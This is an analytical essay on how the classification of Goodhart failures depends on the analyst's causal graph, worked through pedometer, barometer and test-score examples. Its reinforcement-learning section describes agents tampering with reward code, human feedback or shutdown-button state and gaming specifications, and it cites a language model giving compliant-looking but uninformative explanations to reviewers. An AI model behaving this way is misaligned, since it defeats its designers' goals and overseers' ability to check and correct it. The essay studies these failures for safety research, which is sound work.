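# How the Classification of a Goodhart Failure Depends on the Analyst's Causal Model

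## Goodhart's law, the four labels and causal graphs

Goodhart's law is the observation that an observed statistical relationship tends to fail once people rely on it to control an outcome. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and people now invoke it in economics, education, management and machine learning. In each of these fields, people want more of one quantity, the goal (V), but optimise another that is easier to measure, the proxy (U). A Goodhart failure occurs when optimising U yields less V than their earlier relationship suggested.

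Writers often give a Goodhart failure one of four labels: regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial. Two people can agree on every fact about a failure and still choose different labels. Suppose a teacher raises pupils' test scores by changing them in the mark book. The pupils have learned nothing more, and the scores no longer show who learned what. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) classify this failure as causal, assuming that the teacher is the regulator, meaning the person or system that optimises U for the sake of V. They add in a footnote that the failure is adversarial if the teacher is instead an agent whom somebody else regulates. Most teachers are both, because they use scores to guide their own classes and a head teacher uses the same scores to manage the teachers. The analyst, who describes and labels the failure, can start from either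 description, and examining the mark book further will not settle which one to use.

The choice between the causal and adversarial readings matters somewhat, because it determines whether we say the teacher acted on the wrong variable or cheated. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still cites the four-way division, and credits it with separating harmless drift of a proxy from optimisation that searches for the gap between the proxy and the goal.

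### Goodhart's remark of 1975

Charles Goodhart formulated his law while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The sentence appears in a paper on British monetary management that the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1975, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*.

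The blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018) reproduces an unsigned first-person account, in Goodhart's voice, of the background to his remark. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation (the goal) and began to target the quantity of money (the proxy). Each country naturally picked the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The account describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

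So the original law did not include a mechanism. The same account offers two after the fact: the people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities change their own behaviour so that they can claim success. Two analysts could already have disagreed about which of these caused a failure.

### The four labels

Garrabrant (2017) argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, and illustrated each with an example from basketball.

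Regressional failure is the price of selecting on an inexact measure. Whoever picks the cases with the highest U picks partly for V and partly for whatever separates U from V. The model is U = V + N, where N is noise. Suppose V and N vary independently around zero, each following a normal distribution with the same spread. A case with U = 4 then has an expected V of only 2, because on average noise supplies the other half. More generally,

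E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N)),

where the left side means the average V among cases whose proxy equals u. Height helps in basketball, yet the best player of the day stood only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most basic of the four effects, since no inexact measure escapes it. It is also the mildest: a taller recruit is still the better bet. Whether it even comes as a disappointment depends on what the regulator expected. Someone who read U as V expected 4. Someone who had worked out the formula expected 2 and got it.

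Extremal failure occurs when cases with an extreme U differ in kind from the reference population, the ordinary cases in which people first observed the relation. Such cases are rare, so they can all have a low V without much reducing the overall correlation. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball. In Garrabrant's abstract version, points come from a normal distribution in which U and V correlate, but every point outside a large circle around the origin is discarded. Among a few points, the one with the highest U tends to have a good V. Among an enormous number, it lies close to the point on the circle where U is greatest and V is zero. Without the circle, the extremal effect disappears but the regressional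 one remains. Manheim and Garrabrant subdivide extremal failure by whether the regulator fitted too simple a rule or the mechanism itself changes beyond some point.

In a causal failure, the regulator acts on U instead of picking among cases. U and V correlate because V causes U, or because some third thing causes both, and the regulator raises U in a way that leaves V unchanged. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. (The roles are now reversed, with height as the goal and skill at the game as the proxy.) Manheim and Garrabrant define the label slightly differently. For them, a failure is causal when the regulator's own action makes the relationship between U and V collapse, even if the regulator misunderstood nothing. For example, a planner may use an accurate model of wind speeds to site windmills, but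 enough windmills in one place will slow the wind and make the model inaccurate.

Adversarial failure requires a second agent, whose goal W competes with V for the same resources. Once this agent knows that somebody rewards U, it has an incentive to make high U coincide with high W, and the old link between U and V breaks down. For example, aspiring basketball professionals lie about their height. Garrabrant considers adversarial failure the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. In the restatement, however, the second agent causes failure through the other three mechanisms: it can worsen the noise, push cases into an extreme region or interfere with causes. The adversarial label therefore identifies who acted, while the others identify how the relation failed, so one event can easily fit two labels. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that the forms often occur together. In some disputes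 over labels, both parties will be right and will be stressing different parts of what happened.

### Variables, arrows and noise

Words such as "cause", "noise" and "intervene" carry most of the load in these definitions, and a causal graph gives them a precise sense. The graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each arrow meaning that one variable helps to determine the other. Behind the arrows stand equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill:

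- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Each equation has one effect on the left and its causes on the right, and an arrow runs from each cause to the effect. The knob and the flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), while the igniter and the other switches are 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. The arrows hold less information than the equations because they show which variables depend on which, but not how.

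The flame also needs oxygen, but whoever drew the graph left it out, assuming there would be enough. Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables the analyst includes. The knob affects the flame through the gas level, but in a graph without the gas level, an arrow would run straight from the knob to the flame.

The grill example is deterministic. Real data scatter, so modellers add a term to each equation for the influences they have not drawn. In U = V + N, which has an arrow from V to U, N stands for everything that affects the proxy other than the goal and is not drawn as its own variable. If a grill stands on a breezy terrace and the graph has no variable for wind, the gusts that make the flame flicker are part of the noise. Once the modeller adds that variable, with an arrow into Flame, the same gusts are no longer noise, even though the wind itself has not changed.

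In *Goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, Mateusz does not accept that the N of the regressional model is a noise term, because in a causal graph no other variable may influence a random term. If the regulator's action can raise U without acting through V, the graph needs an arrow from the action to U, and Mateusz takes that arrow to be what Garrabrant meant by noise.

### Reading the dial and setting it

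A barometer illustrates the difference between selection and intervention. Air pressure (P) moves the needle and also affects whether a storm comes. Let U be the reading and V the fairness of the weather. Neither causes the other, but P causes both, so the graph is U ← P → V. A simple model is U = P + N₁ and V = P + N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are separate noise terms.

Someone who goes walking only on days with a high reading is selecting, which means picking cases with a high U from those that already exist without changing any of them. A high reading makes high pressure likely, which in turn makes fair weather likely, so the walker stays mostly dry. If P and both noise terms vary independently and equally around zero, the expected V given a reading of u is u/2. The regressional example has the same shrinkage by half, although there the goal caused the proxy and here it does not.

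Suppose the walker now opens the case and pushes the needle to "fair". This is an intervention, which sets a variable to a value by outside action and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the equations, U = u replaces U = P + N₁, and in the graph, the arrow from P to U disappears. Everything else stays the same, so the expected V is zero, the average for all days, however far the needle has moved. The usual notation is E[V | U = u] for selection and E[V | do(U = u)] for intervention. An intervention changes what lies downstream of the variable but not the variable's causes. For example, if someone pours kerosene on the grill and lights a low flame with a match, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays at 3.

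Garrabrant turns this into a test. A causal failure, unlike the other three, goes away if the regulator samples a case with a high U instead of causing U to be high. Applying the test requires a clear account of what counts as causing the high value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* considers an experimenter who looks up the air pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer's needle to match. The needle still correlates with the weather without causing it, because the experimenter based the setting on the pressure. Whether moving the needle counts as an intervention therefore depends partly on how the experimenter chose the setting.

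### The world, the regulator's model and the analyst's model

A case like the barometer involves three things that are easy to confuse. The first is the actual causal structure, in which pressure drives both the needle and the weather. The second is the model the regulator acted on, which for the walker with the open case presumably had an arrow from needle to weather. The third is the model the analyst later uses to explain why the walker got wet.

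Manheim and Garrabrant's diagrams use dashed lines for the true causal path and dotted lines for the one the regulator assumed. They hold that if the regulator has the arrows wrong but only selects, the result is a worse regressional failure or an extremal one, not a causal one. Manheim's post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* repeats this point. Conversely, the windmill planner's case is a causal failure that involves no mistake about causes. Mateusz disagrees, and traces every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of causal relationships. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Mateusz requires that the result fall short of what the regulator expected, so a planner who foresaw the slower wind has not failed by that standard, but has failed if the result is measured against the earlier relation between U and V.

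The analyst's model gets less attention, perhaps because an analyst writing with hindsight seems to be simply reporting what happened. But the analyst also has to decide which influences to draw and which to leave in N, whether somebody picked a high U or produced it, where the ordinary range ends, and whom to treat as the regulator. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald quotes the philosophers Blanchard and Schaffer's reminder that causal models are representations, so we can always ask whether they are faithful. Several graphs may be faithful to the same event but leave out different things.

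*A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* shows this effect in practice. The writer takes agreement as a proxy for good reasoning and tries to classify a case where someone gains power and others start agreeing with them more. The writer chose adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, without learning any new facts about the case. If the others are deceiving the powerful person, the case looks adversarial. If power is just another factor that raises agreement, it looks like noise, which makes the case regressional. This is one person's report about a loosely described case, and a fuller description might have kept the label from changing.

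In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) had a language model decide invented banking cases under a written policy. In 27% of the cases the model passed to a human reviewer, its explanation looked compliant but gave the reviewer no useful information. They label this failure regressional, but they explain it by common causes of proxy and goal that break down outside the training distribution. Common causes are typical of the causal label, and a departure from the familiar range defines the extremal one. The regressional label may be a mistake, but the measurements can't settle that, since the 27% would be the same under any of the three labels. The open question is how far the label depends on the analyst's model when the causal structure of the world and the regulator's beliefs are held fixed.

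## One failure that fits three labels: a worked example

In this invented example, the numbers stay fixed and only the description changes. Suppose an employer wants fit staff and judges their fitness (the goal, V) by their daily step count on a pedometer (the proxy, U). People also walk for reasons unrelated to fitness, such as owning a dog, delivering post or living far from the station, and N stands for all of these together. Each quantity is measured in standard deviations from the average person, so 0 is average and 2 is high.

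In the ordinary data V and N vary independently, each following a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and

U = 0.6V + 0.8N.

The variance of U is then 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the correlation between U and V is 0.6. Among people with a step count of u, V averages 0.6u and N averages 0.8u. Ordinary people with U = 2 therefore have V = 1.2 and N = 1.6 on average. These averages are consistent with U = 2, since 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.

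The employer now starts a scheme to get a workforce with high step counts. Its members average U = 2, V = 0 and N = 2.5. They walk a great deal but are no fitter than other people, although the old relation predicted an average V of 1.2. Chance could explain one such member, because V varies widely among people who walk this much, and about 1 in 15 of them fall below 0. But an average of 0 over a hundred members is far too low to be due to chance.

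Subtracting fitness's part, 0.6V, from the step count U leaves 2, and dividing that by 0.8 gives N = 2.5, so nobody has to measure N. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also splits a proxy into goal and error, and it acknowledges that the error may be an unnatural thing to single out in the real world. Here, N might be a real feature of people's lives or only the remainder from this calculation, and the three readings below treat it differently.

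### Picking people rich in noise

On the regressional reading, N is noise, and the employer picked people with high step counts and got plenty of N along with them.

The verbal description fits this case, but the numbers don't match. Picking people with U = 2 from the ordinary staff yields an N of 1.6 and a V of 1.2. Stronger selection by the employer wouldn't explain the difference either. In a model where the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the genuine share of any gain in the proxy as the squared correlation between proxy and goal, however strong the selection. Here that share is 0.36, so fitness supplies 0.72 of the 2 units at U = 2 and 1.44 of the 4 units at U = 4, whereas in the scheme it supplies none.

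*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that plain regressional selection is not a Goodhart failure, because the proxy was already imperfect and is no worse at the top of its range. Regression explains why V is 1.2 when a naive employer hoped for 2, but it doesn't explain the drop from 1.2 to 0.

To produce that drop by selection alone, the employer must have picked from a different set of people. We can use the earlier shrinkage formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also give in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, to see how different. Let the noise coefficient be s instead of 0.8, so that U = 0.6V + sN. The goal's part, 0.6V, has variance 0.36 and the noise's part has variance s². At U = 2 the goal's part averages 2 × 0.36/(0.36 + s²), and dividing by 0.6 gives

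E[V | U = 2] = 1.2/(0.36 + s²).

| Noise coefficient s | Average V at U = 2 | Correlation of U and V | Candidates with U above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (ordinary staff) | 1.20 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 35% |

The average never quite reaches 0, but at s = 5 a sample of a hundred members would be too small to detect the difference. So the regressional reading is still possible if the candidates' other reasons for walking varied about six times as much as those of ordinary staff. Perhaps the employer advertised nationally and drew both postmen with long walking routes and people who hardly leave the house. In that pool a step count of 2 is unremarkable, and the pedometer was already a poor guide to fitness before anyone used it for selection.

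Even then, the regressional label is open to dispute. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a regulator who overlooks an additional cause of the proxy. If that cause varies in the way the regulator assumed the error would, they call the result a worsened regressional effect. If it varies differently, they call the result model insufficiency, which they count as extremal. The employer who assumed s = 0.8 but encountered s = 5 seems to fit the second case, so the assumption that supports the regressional label is also a reason to call the failure extremal.

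### Noise with a heavy tail

An analyst can also save the regressional reading by keeping the ordinary staff and assuming that the noise is heavy-tailed instead of normal. With normal noise, very large values are so rare that a high U most likely comes from a fairly high V and a fairly high N. Extreme values are much less rare with heavy-tailed noise, so a high U most likely comes from an enormous N and an unexceptional V.

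*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for selection. Suppose the error is independent of V and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's. As the threshold on U rises, the average V of the cases above it falls back to V's overall mean. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, average V instead grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers a goal uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with noise that follows a power law. As selection gets stronger, the average goal value first climbs, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection. That end point resembles the employer's result.

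However, U = 2 is not very extreme. We can imitate a heavy tail by supposing that 1 in 100 of the ordinary staff have noise with s = 5 while the rest have s = 0.8. Average V is then still about 1.2 at U = 2. It rises to 1.6 at U = 3, falls to 0.5 at U = 4 and reaches 0.1 at U = 5. A few people with highly variable habits can therefore make selection fail at very high U, but they barely affect it at U = 2, where the employer was selecting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar delay when goal and noise both followed power laws. Selection became harmful only once it kept about one case in four million, although their noise was far smaller relative to the goal than the employer's. A heavy tail would be a good explanation if the members averaged U = 5, but at U = 2 the tail would have to be so thick that it should have been visible in the ordinary data.

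### Setting N to 2.5

The causal reading starts from a different story about what the employer did. Instead of choosing people by their step counts, the employer moved the staff car park a long way from the office. Everyone now has a strong reason to walk that has nothing to do with how fit they are, and N stands at 2.5. The graph has one arrow from V to U and another from N to U. Since V is not downstream of N, setting N leaves fitness alone:

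E[V | do(N = 2.5)] = 0,

and the step count averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. All three averages come out exactly, with the original equation and the original staff.

This reading fits better than the regressional one, but it requires two assumptions. The first is that the employer can push N to a level that only about 6 ordinary people in 1,000 exceed, which seems easy enough with a car park. The second is that walking more does not make people fitter. Most doctors would dispute that, but the ordinary data can't refute it. If we reverse the arrow and write V = 0.6U + 0.8E, where E stands for the other influences on fitness and is independent of U, the equation generates exactly the same spread of step counts and fitness as before. The two models are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same data so long as nobody intervenes. Their predictions differ for the car park,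 because if steps drive fitness at that rate, the longer walk should have raised V to 1.2.

An analyst could accept the whole car-park story and still reject the causal label. For Mateusz, the walk from the car park would be the direct route from action to proxy that makes a failure regressional. A causal failure requires a mistake about the graph's structure, such as believing that the action is upstream of the goal when it is not. An employer who believed the walk would improve fitness has also made that mistake, so both labels apply.

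One awkward case falls between picking and setting. Suppose the employer recruits people because they own several large dogs, ignoring their step counts. Among ordinary people with N = 2.5, average V is 0, because V and N are independent. The employer has changed nobody's habits and does not need an unusually noisy pool, yet gets exactly U = 2 and V = 0. This looks like a literal case of regressional Goodhart, in which an optimiser picks cases with high N. However, an employer who can choose people by N must be able to observe it, and N is then a named variable. The sampling test from *Goodhart Taxonomy* points towards the causal label, since choosing by step count would bring V back to 1.2, even though nobody intervened on anything.

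### A break at U = 1.9

On the extremal reading, walking does build fitness, at a rate of 0.6 for each unit of U, until U reaches 1.9. Beyond that, strain and exhaustion cancel the benefit, and V averages 0. The arrow runs from U to V, and N does not appear in the graph. The 2.5 is just the remainder from an equation that no longer applies. It doesn't matter whether the employer picked heavy walkers or made people walk, provided nearly all members are above 1.9, because members below it would raise the average V.

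In the other two readings, ordinary people with U = 2 have an average V of 1.2. In the extremal reading they do not, because V collapses above 1.9, so the employer must have got that figure by extending a line fitted to people who walk less. An employer who had observed a large group of ordinary staff at U = 2, with V averaging 1.2, could rule out the extremal reading.

Most employers would not have such a group. Only about 3 ordinary people in 100 have a step count above 1.9, and a sample of 30 has roughly a 40% chance of including none of them. Even a sample of 100 might not reveal the break, because the break lowers the overall correlation only from 0.60 to about 0.52, a difference that chance could easily produce at that sample size.

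*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a smaller example built the same way, in which a language model can give three answers to a prompt. The first two each have a probability of 49% and the third has 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward, which mixes acceptability with a spurious score, rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across answers sampled from the model before optimisation, reward and acceptability correlate at almost 0.9. However, the third answer has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability, and strong optimisation moves probability towards it. Here too, the reward is a sum of the goal and something else, so an analyst could describe the spurious score as noise. The extremal description is also tempting because the worst answer rarely appears before optimisation.

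The weak point of the extremal reading is the position of the break. The value 1.9 is suspiciously convenient because it lies just below the scheme's average and just beyond most of the data. If the break were at U = 1, 16 ordinary people in 100 would be above it, and a modest sample would have revealed it. An analyst who puts the break at 1.9 after seeing the result has put it where the old observations could hardly have ruled it out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it). In the employer's case, the region above the break contains only three ordinary people in a hundred, so it could count as either inside or outside that range.

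Still, a break may be closer than independent noise to what people usually fear from a proxy. In a review under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a reader objects that the two parts of a proxy are rarely independent, because the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary domain that led people to choose it but may be unrelated to the goal elsewhere. Smiling faces indicate happy people, for example, but not in a world with far more artificial faces than human ones. If that is right, the extremal reading is more plausible from the start, which the employer's averages alone can't show.

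### The three choices that moved the label

The averages were the same throughout. Some of the differences were factual, such as whether the car park moved, and later evidence could settle them. But the analyst had to make three modelling choices before any label fit, and a wrong choice could lead the employer to choose the wrong remedy.

1. Is N noise or a variable? As noise, N is a remainder that comes along with a high step count. As a variable, it is a car park or a dog, which somebody can move or choose by.

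2. Does the optimiser select or intervene? Selecting ordinary people with U = 2 gives a V of 1.2, and setting N to 2.5 gives 0. To get close to 0 by selecting on U, the analyst has to change the pool or the shape of the relation.

3. What range and what functional form count as normal? A straight line through all the ordinary data makes V = 1.2 an established fact about people with U = 2. A line that stops at 1.9 makes it a guess. The choice of reference population belongs here too, since 0.8 and 5 are both possible noise coefficients, and the analyst has to decide whose walking habits are the ordinary ones.

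## Noise or unmodelled cause: regressional against causal

"Noise" covers whatever a model leaves out, so an analyst can reduce it by drawing another variable. In the pedometer example, U = 0.6V + 0.8N, and N contained every reason for walking other than fitness. One such reason is the walk to the office from the car or the station. Let D be the length of that walk, in standard deviations from the average, and let R stand for the remaining reasons. If D and R are independent of each other and of V, we can write N = 0.6D + 0.8R, which gives

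U = 0.6V + 0.48D + 0.64R.

The data on step counts and fitness are unchanged. For staff with U = 2, the average N of 1.6 now corresponds to averages of D = 0.96 and R = 1.28.

The new graph includes D, the distance to the car park. An employer who moves the car park further away raises D, which raises U but leaves V alone, so the failure is causal. An analyst using the old graph, which had no D, would have seen only people with a lot of noise, and the failure would have seemed regressional. If the employer only picks people with high step counts, the failure is still regressional even with D in the graph, because this selection favours a high D just as it favoured a high N.

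The choice can determine whether there was a Goodhart failure at all. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* favours counting only failures that go beyond the "irreducible error" of an imperfect correlation. But how much error is irreducible depends on what people have measured. An employer who knows D can subtract 0.48D from each step count, which raises the correlation with fitness from 0.60 to 0.68.

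### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal failures by which variable the regulator sets.

The regulator may set a shared cause, X, of the proxy and the goal. In their example, pupils' scores on two tests correlate, and a teacher trains general test-taking skill, X. The scores are U = X + N₁ and V = X + N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are noise. Before the training, X, N₁ and N₂ are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, so pupils with U = 3 have an average V of 1.5. If the teacher raises every pupil's X to 3, both scores average 3 and their correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.

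This failure is odd because V is now twice what the old relation predicted for U = 3. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the overall outcome need not be worse. The problem arises when somebody then picks the pupils with the highest U, because an extra point of U used to go with half an extra point of V and now goes with none.

The regulator may instead set an intermediary, a variable on the path from goal to proxy. For example, a pupil's learning affects the answers they write, and the answers determine the mark. A teacher who dictates the answers raises the marks without affecting learning, and the marks no longer depend on learning.

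In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes the marks in a mark book. If the teacher changes only some of the marks, the marks as a whole become less informative but not useless.

These subtypes also depend on how the analyst draws the causal graph. An analyst who leaves out the pupils' answers would describe the dictation as metric manipulation, because the answers are then just part of the process that produces a mark. A change of subtype matters less than a change from regressional to causal, since under both descriptions the teacher intervened and learning did not improve.

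### A regulator with the wrong graph

Regulators who misunderstand the causal graph but only select, without intervening, get a regressional or extremal failure, not a causal one. Manheim and Garrabrant describe several ways of misunderstanding the graph.

A regulator may overlook an intermediary between V and U and believe that V acts on U directly. The intermediary also varies independently of V, so it adds a term to the error.

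Overlooking a shared cause can do more damage. If pressure drives both a barometer's reading and the weather, then among cases with the same pressure the reading and the weather are uncorrelated. Suppose a walker owns ten barometers and each morning trusts the one with the highest reading. All ten are exposed to the same pressure, so their readings differ only because of their separate errors. Manheim and Garrabrant write that selection with the shared cause fixed resembles an extremal failure, because the regime has changed. But none of the readings needs to be unusual, and picking the barometer with the largest upward error also fits the regressional description.

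The regulator may also overlook a cause of the proxy. The label then depends on whether this cause varies as the regulator assumed the error would, as in the pedometer example. Suppose the regulator believes that U = V + N, with V and N both standard normal, and so expects V to average half of U. In fact, U = V + N + X, where X is independent of the other two. The table compares two versions of X with almost the same variance.

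| Proxy value U | V the regulator expects | Average V if X is standard normal | Average V if X is 10 in 1 case in 100 and otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 2.3 | −1.5 |

When X is normal, the regulator gets less than expected everywhere, but a higher U still means a higher V. This is the worsened regressional failure. In the last column, the regulator's rule works at U = 4 but fails by U = 7, where nearly all cases have X = 10. V and N must then add up to −3, so V averages −1.5. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this an extremal failure due to model insufficiency. If X acts nonlinearly, they call it a change of regime, their other extremal subtype.

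The ignored cause therefore gets one of two labels, depending on how the shape of its distribution compares with that of the error the regulator assumed. Many regulators assume nothing definite about the error, so the analyst has to supply the assumption. An analyst who allows heavy-tailed noise from the start can keep the regressional label for the last column too.

Ignoring the causal structure matters whether a failure is labelled regressional or causal. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi distinguish three causal structures (confounding, "mirror confounding" and a cascade), some with hidden variables. They conclude that training a model without accounting for the causal structure can make the proxy and the true goal diverge.

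### Tampering and the reward code

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that bring it a high numerical reward. The reward is the proxy U, and the task the designer had in mind is the goal V. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe tampering with this reward by the graph

V → U ← W.

Doing the task raises the reward, but so does changing W. They suggest W could be the reward function's parameters, the human feedback used in training, the parameters that determine what the system observes, or the state of its shutdown button. A system that intervenes on W raises U without raising V, so they label tampering causal.

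*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which Krakovna and Kumar co-wrote, describes a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose the agent changes the reward program so that each rock counts as plus one, then pushes three rocks into the goal area. It receives a reward of 3 without delivering any diamonds.

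The causal label applies only if W appears in the graph, and the usual model omits it. A standard reinforcement learning problem has states, actions and rewards, and a fixed function computes each reward from the state. To represent tampering, Everitt and colleagues had to add the reward parameters as variables. In their definition, the user assumes certain conditions under which the program's reward should match the intended one, and an agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making some of those conditions fail.

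In a model without W, tampering can look like an extremal failure. Everitt and colleagues remark that for an agent acting in the wider world, the state might be that of the entire universe. The state then includes the reward program, along with the rocks and diamonds. An agent that rewrites the program has reached an unusual state in which reward no longer matches the task, which is how Krakovna and Kumar describe an extremal failure.

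A bug in some versions of *Super Mario* shows how close the two descriptions are. Certain sequences of moves make the game run arbitrary code, which Everitt and colleagues use as an example of how an agent might tamper with its score. An agent that does this has intervened on W if the graph contains the game's code. If the graph contains only moves, positions and the score, the agent has reached an unusual state of the game in which a high score no longer indicates good play.

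Krakovna and Kumar's larger aim was to match the four labels to an existing classification of specification problems, meaning the ways in which a system's objective can depart from its designer's wishes. They arrange five versions of the objective in a row. The ideal specification is what the designer wants. The model specification is the best approximation that the chosen formalism allows, the design specification is the objective as stated, and the implementation specification is the code that runs. The revealed specification is the objective that one would infer from the system's behaviour. Each gap between neighbours has its own problems:

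| Gap | Problems | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | Even the best available proxy differs from the goal | Regressional |
| Model to design | Specification gaming, side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | Tampering | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | Robustness problems, such as unsafe exploration | No single label |

Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. Their example is a boat-racing agent that circles and hits the same reward blocks repeatedly instead of following the track. They call this a change of regime, because the reward does not match the goal outside the domain it was designed for. A side effect, such as a broken vase, occurs when the objective leaves out something the designer cares about. They classify this as model insufficiency.

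A causal graph could describe the boat example just as well. Progress round the track makes the boat hit blocks, and hitting blocks raises the score. By circling, the agent intervenes on an intermediate variable, setting the number of hits without making progress. Krakovna and Kumar's extremal label depends on leaving the hits out of the graph, just as their causal label for tampering depends on including W.

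They are unsure whether the model specification separates regressional from extremal failures, because a poor choice of formalism could depart from the goal systematically and produce extremal effects. They also do not know where adversarial failures belong, since an adversary can exploit any difference between goal and proxy. In an update, they place mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model pursues an objective, in the last gap rather than among the tampering problems. They add that it can take any of the four labels when viewed from one level down. They express no such doubts about labelling tampering as causal, although that label requires a firm boundary between the design and its implementation.

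### Can an action change noise?

Mateusz argues that the supposed noise in a regressional failure is not actually noise. He wrote his typology in March 2025 at the research organisation Convergence Analysis and credits the ideas to a colleague, Justin. They are presumably Mateusz Bagiński and Justin Shovelain, whom LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)* page lists as joint authors of another post.

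His basic graph is A → V → U, where an action A affects the goal V, which affects the proxy U. Because nothing in a graph can influence a random term, he adds a second arrow directly from A to U for any effect of the action on U that doesn't go through V.

The argument is valid for actions, but selection does not need the second arrow. When the employer picks people with U = 2, the group has a high average N of 1.6, although nobody's N has changed. This happens even if N is as random as Mateusz requires.

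He could reply that the employer has changed the workforce. If the variables describe the workforce rather than the individual people in it, a hiring rule is an action. It raises the average step count partly by raising average fitness and partly by bringing in more people who have dogs or long walks from the station, which gives the two arrows he wants. So the direct arrow is a reasonable reading of noise if the analyst chooses to model the workforce, but a mistaken one if the analyst chooses to model each person.

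A bigger difficulty is that others use the same arrow to define causal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant call an action that reaches U without passing through the goal V metric manipulation, and Krakovna and Kumar call it tampering if it works through W. Mateusz's wording does leave room for a distinction. In his regressional failure, the action reaches U both through the goal and around it, while in his main example of a causal failure, the action does not affect the goal. A teacher who drills pupils on old exam papers probably teaches them something and also inflates their marks, so Mateusz would call the disappointing result regressional. Altering the mark book teaches nothing, and he would call that causal if the teacher had expected it to help. Manheim and Garrabrant would have to count both teachers as intervening.

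Mateusz does not apply his own rule consistently either. He classes the case where an adversary has selected what looks like noise as a mistake about random terms, but by his definition a term that an adversary influences isn't random.

### Power, email and empty tests

In *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, Ben Pace could not settle on a label for someone whose growing power makes others agree with them. His remarks on noise help explain why. He glosses noise as "other uncorrelated variables", and he describes a person who gains power as having found "a noise variable". In this usage, a variable can still be noise even if it has a name and somebody deliberately increases it.

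Adding the omitted variable to the causal graph separates two of Pace's cases. In the first, you look for good reasoners by picking the people who agree with you most, and you end up with people who share your training in economics. Shared training raises agreement, but you haven't changed anyone's training, so the failure is regressional even with training in the graph. In the second, a manager notices that people agree more when the manager stands up and speaks forcefully, and so does it more often. This failure is causal, because the manager has increased a cause of agreement that has nothing to do with good reasoning. Pace classifies it as adversarial, while stressing that the manager means well and isn't trying to grab power. His reason seems to be that the employees have an incentive to agree. They do, but the manager's own action fits the causal definition better. Pace felt that many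 of his causal examples could move back to regressional, but he wasn't sure why.

A reader replying to Pace gave a neater example. An empty inbox is a decent sign that you have dealt with your email, until you set up a filter that deletes every incoming message. The reader called this regressional, but by the definitions it is causal, because the filter empties the inbox without you dealing with any email. It also passes Garrabrant's sampling test. On most days when the inbox happened to be empty before the filter existed, you had dealt with your email. The reader was using a different criterion, based on when the proxy fails. On that criterion, a regressional proxy stops working as soon as anyone optimises it, while an extremal one works for a while first. The reader could apply it without drawing a causal graph, and so never had to include the filter as a variable.

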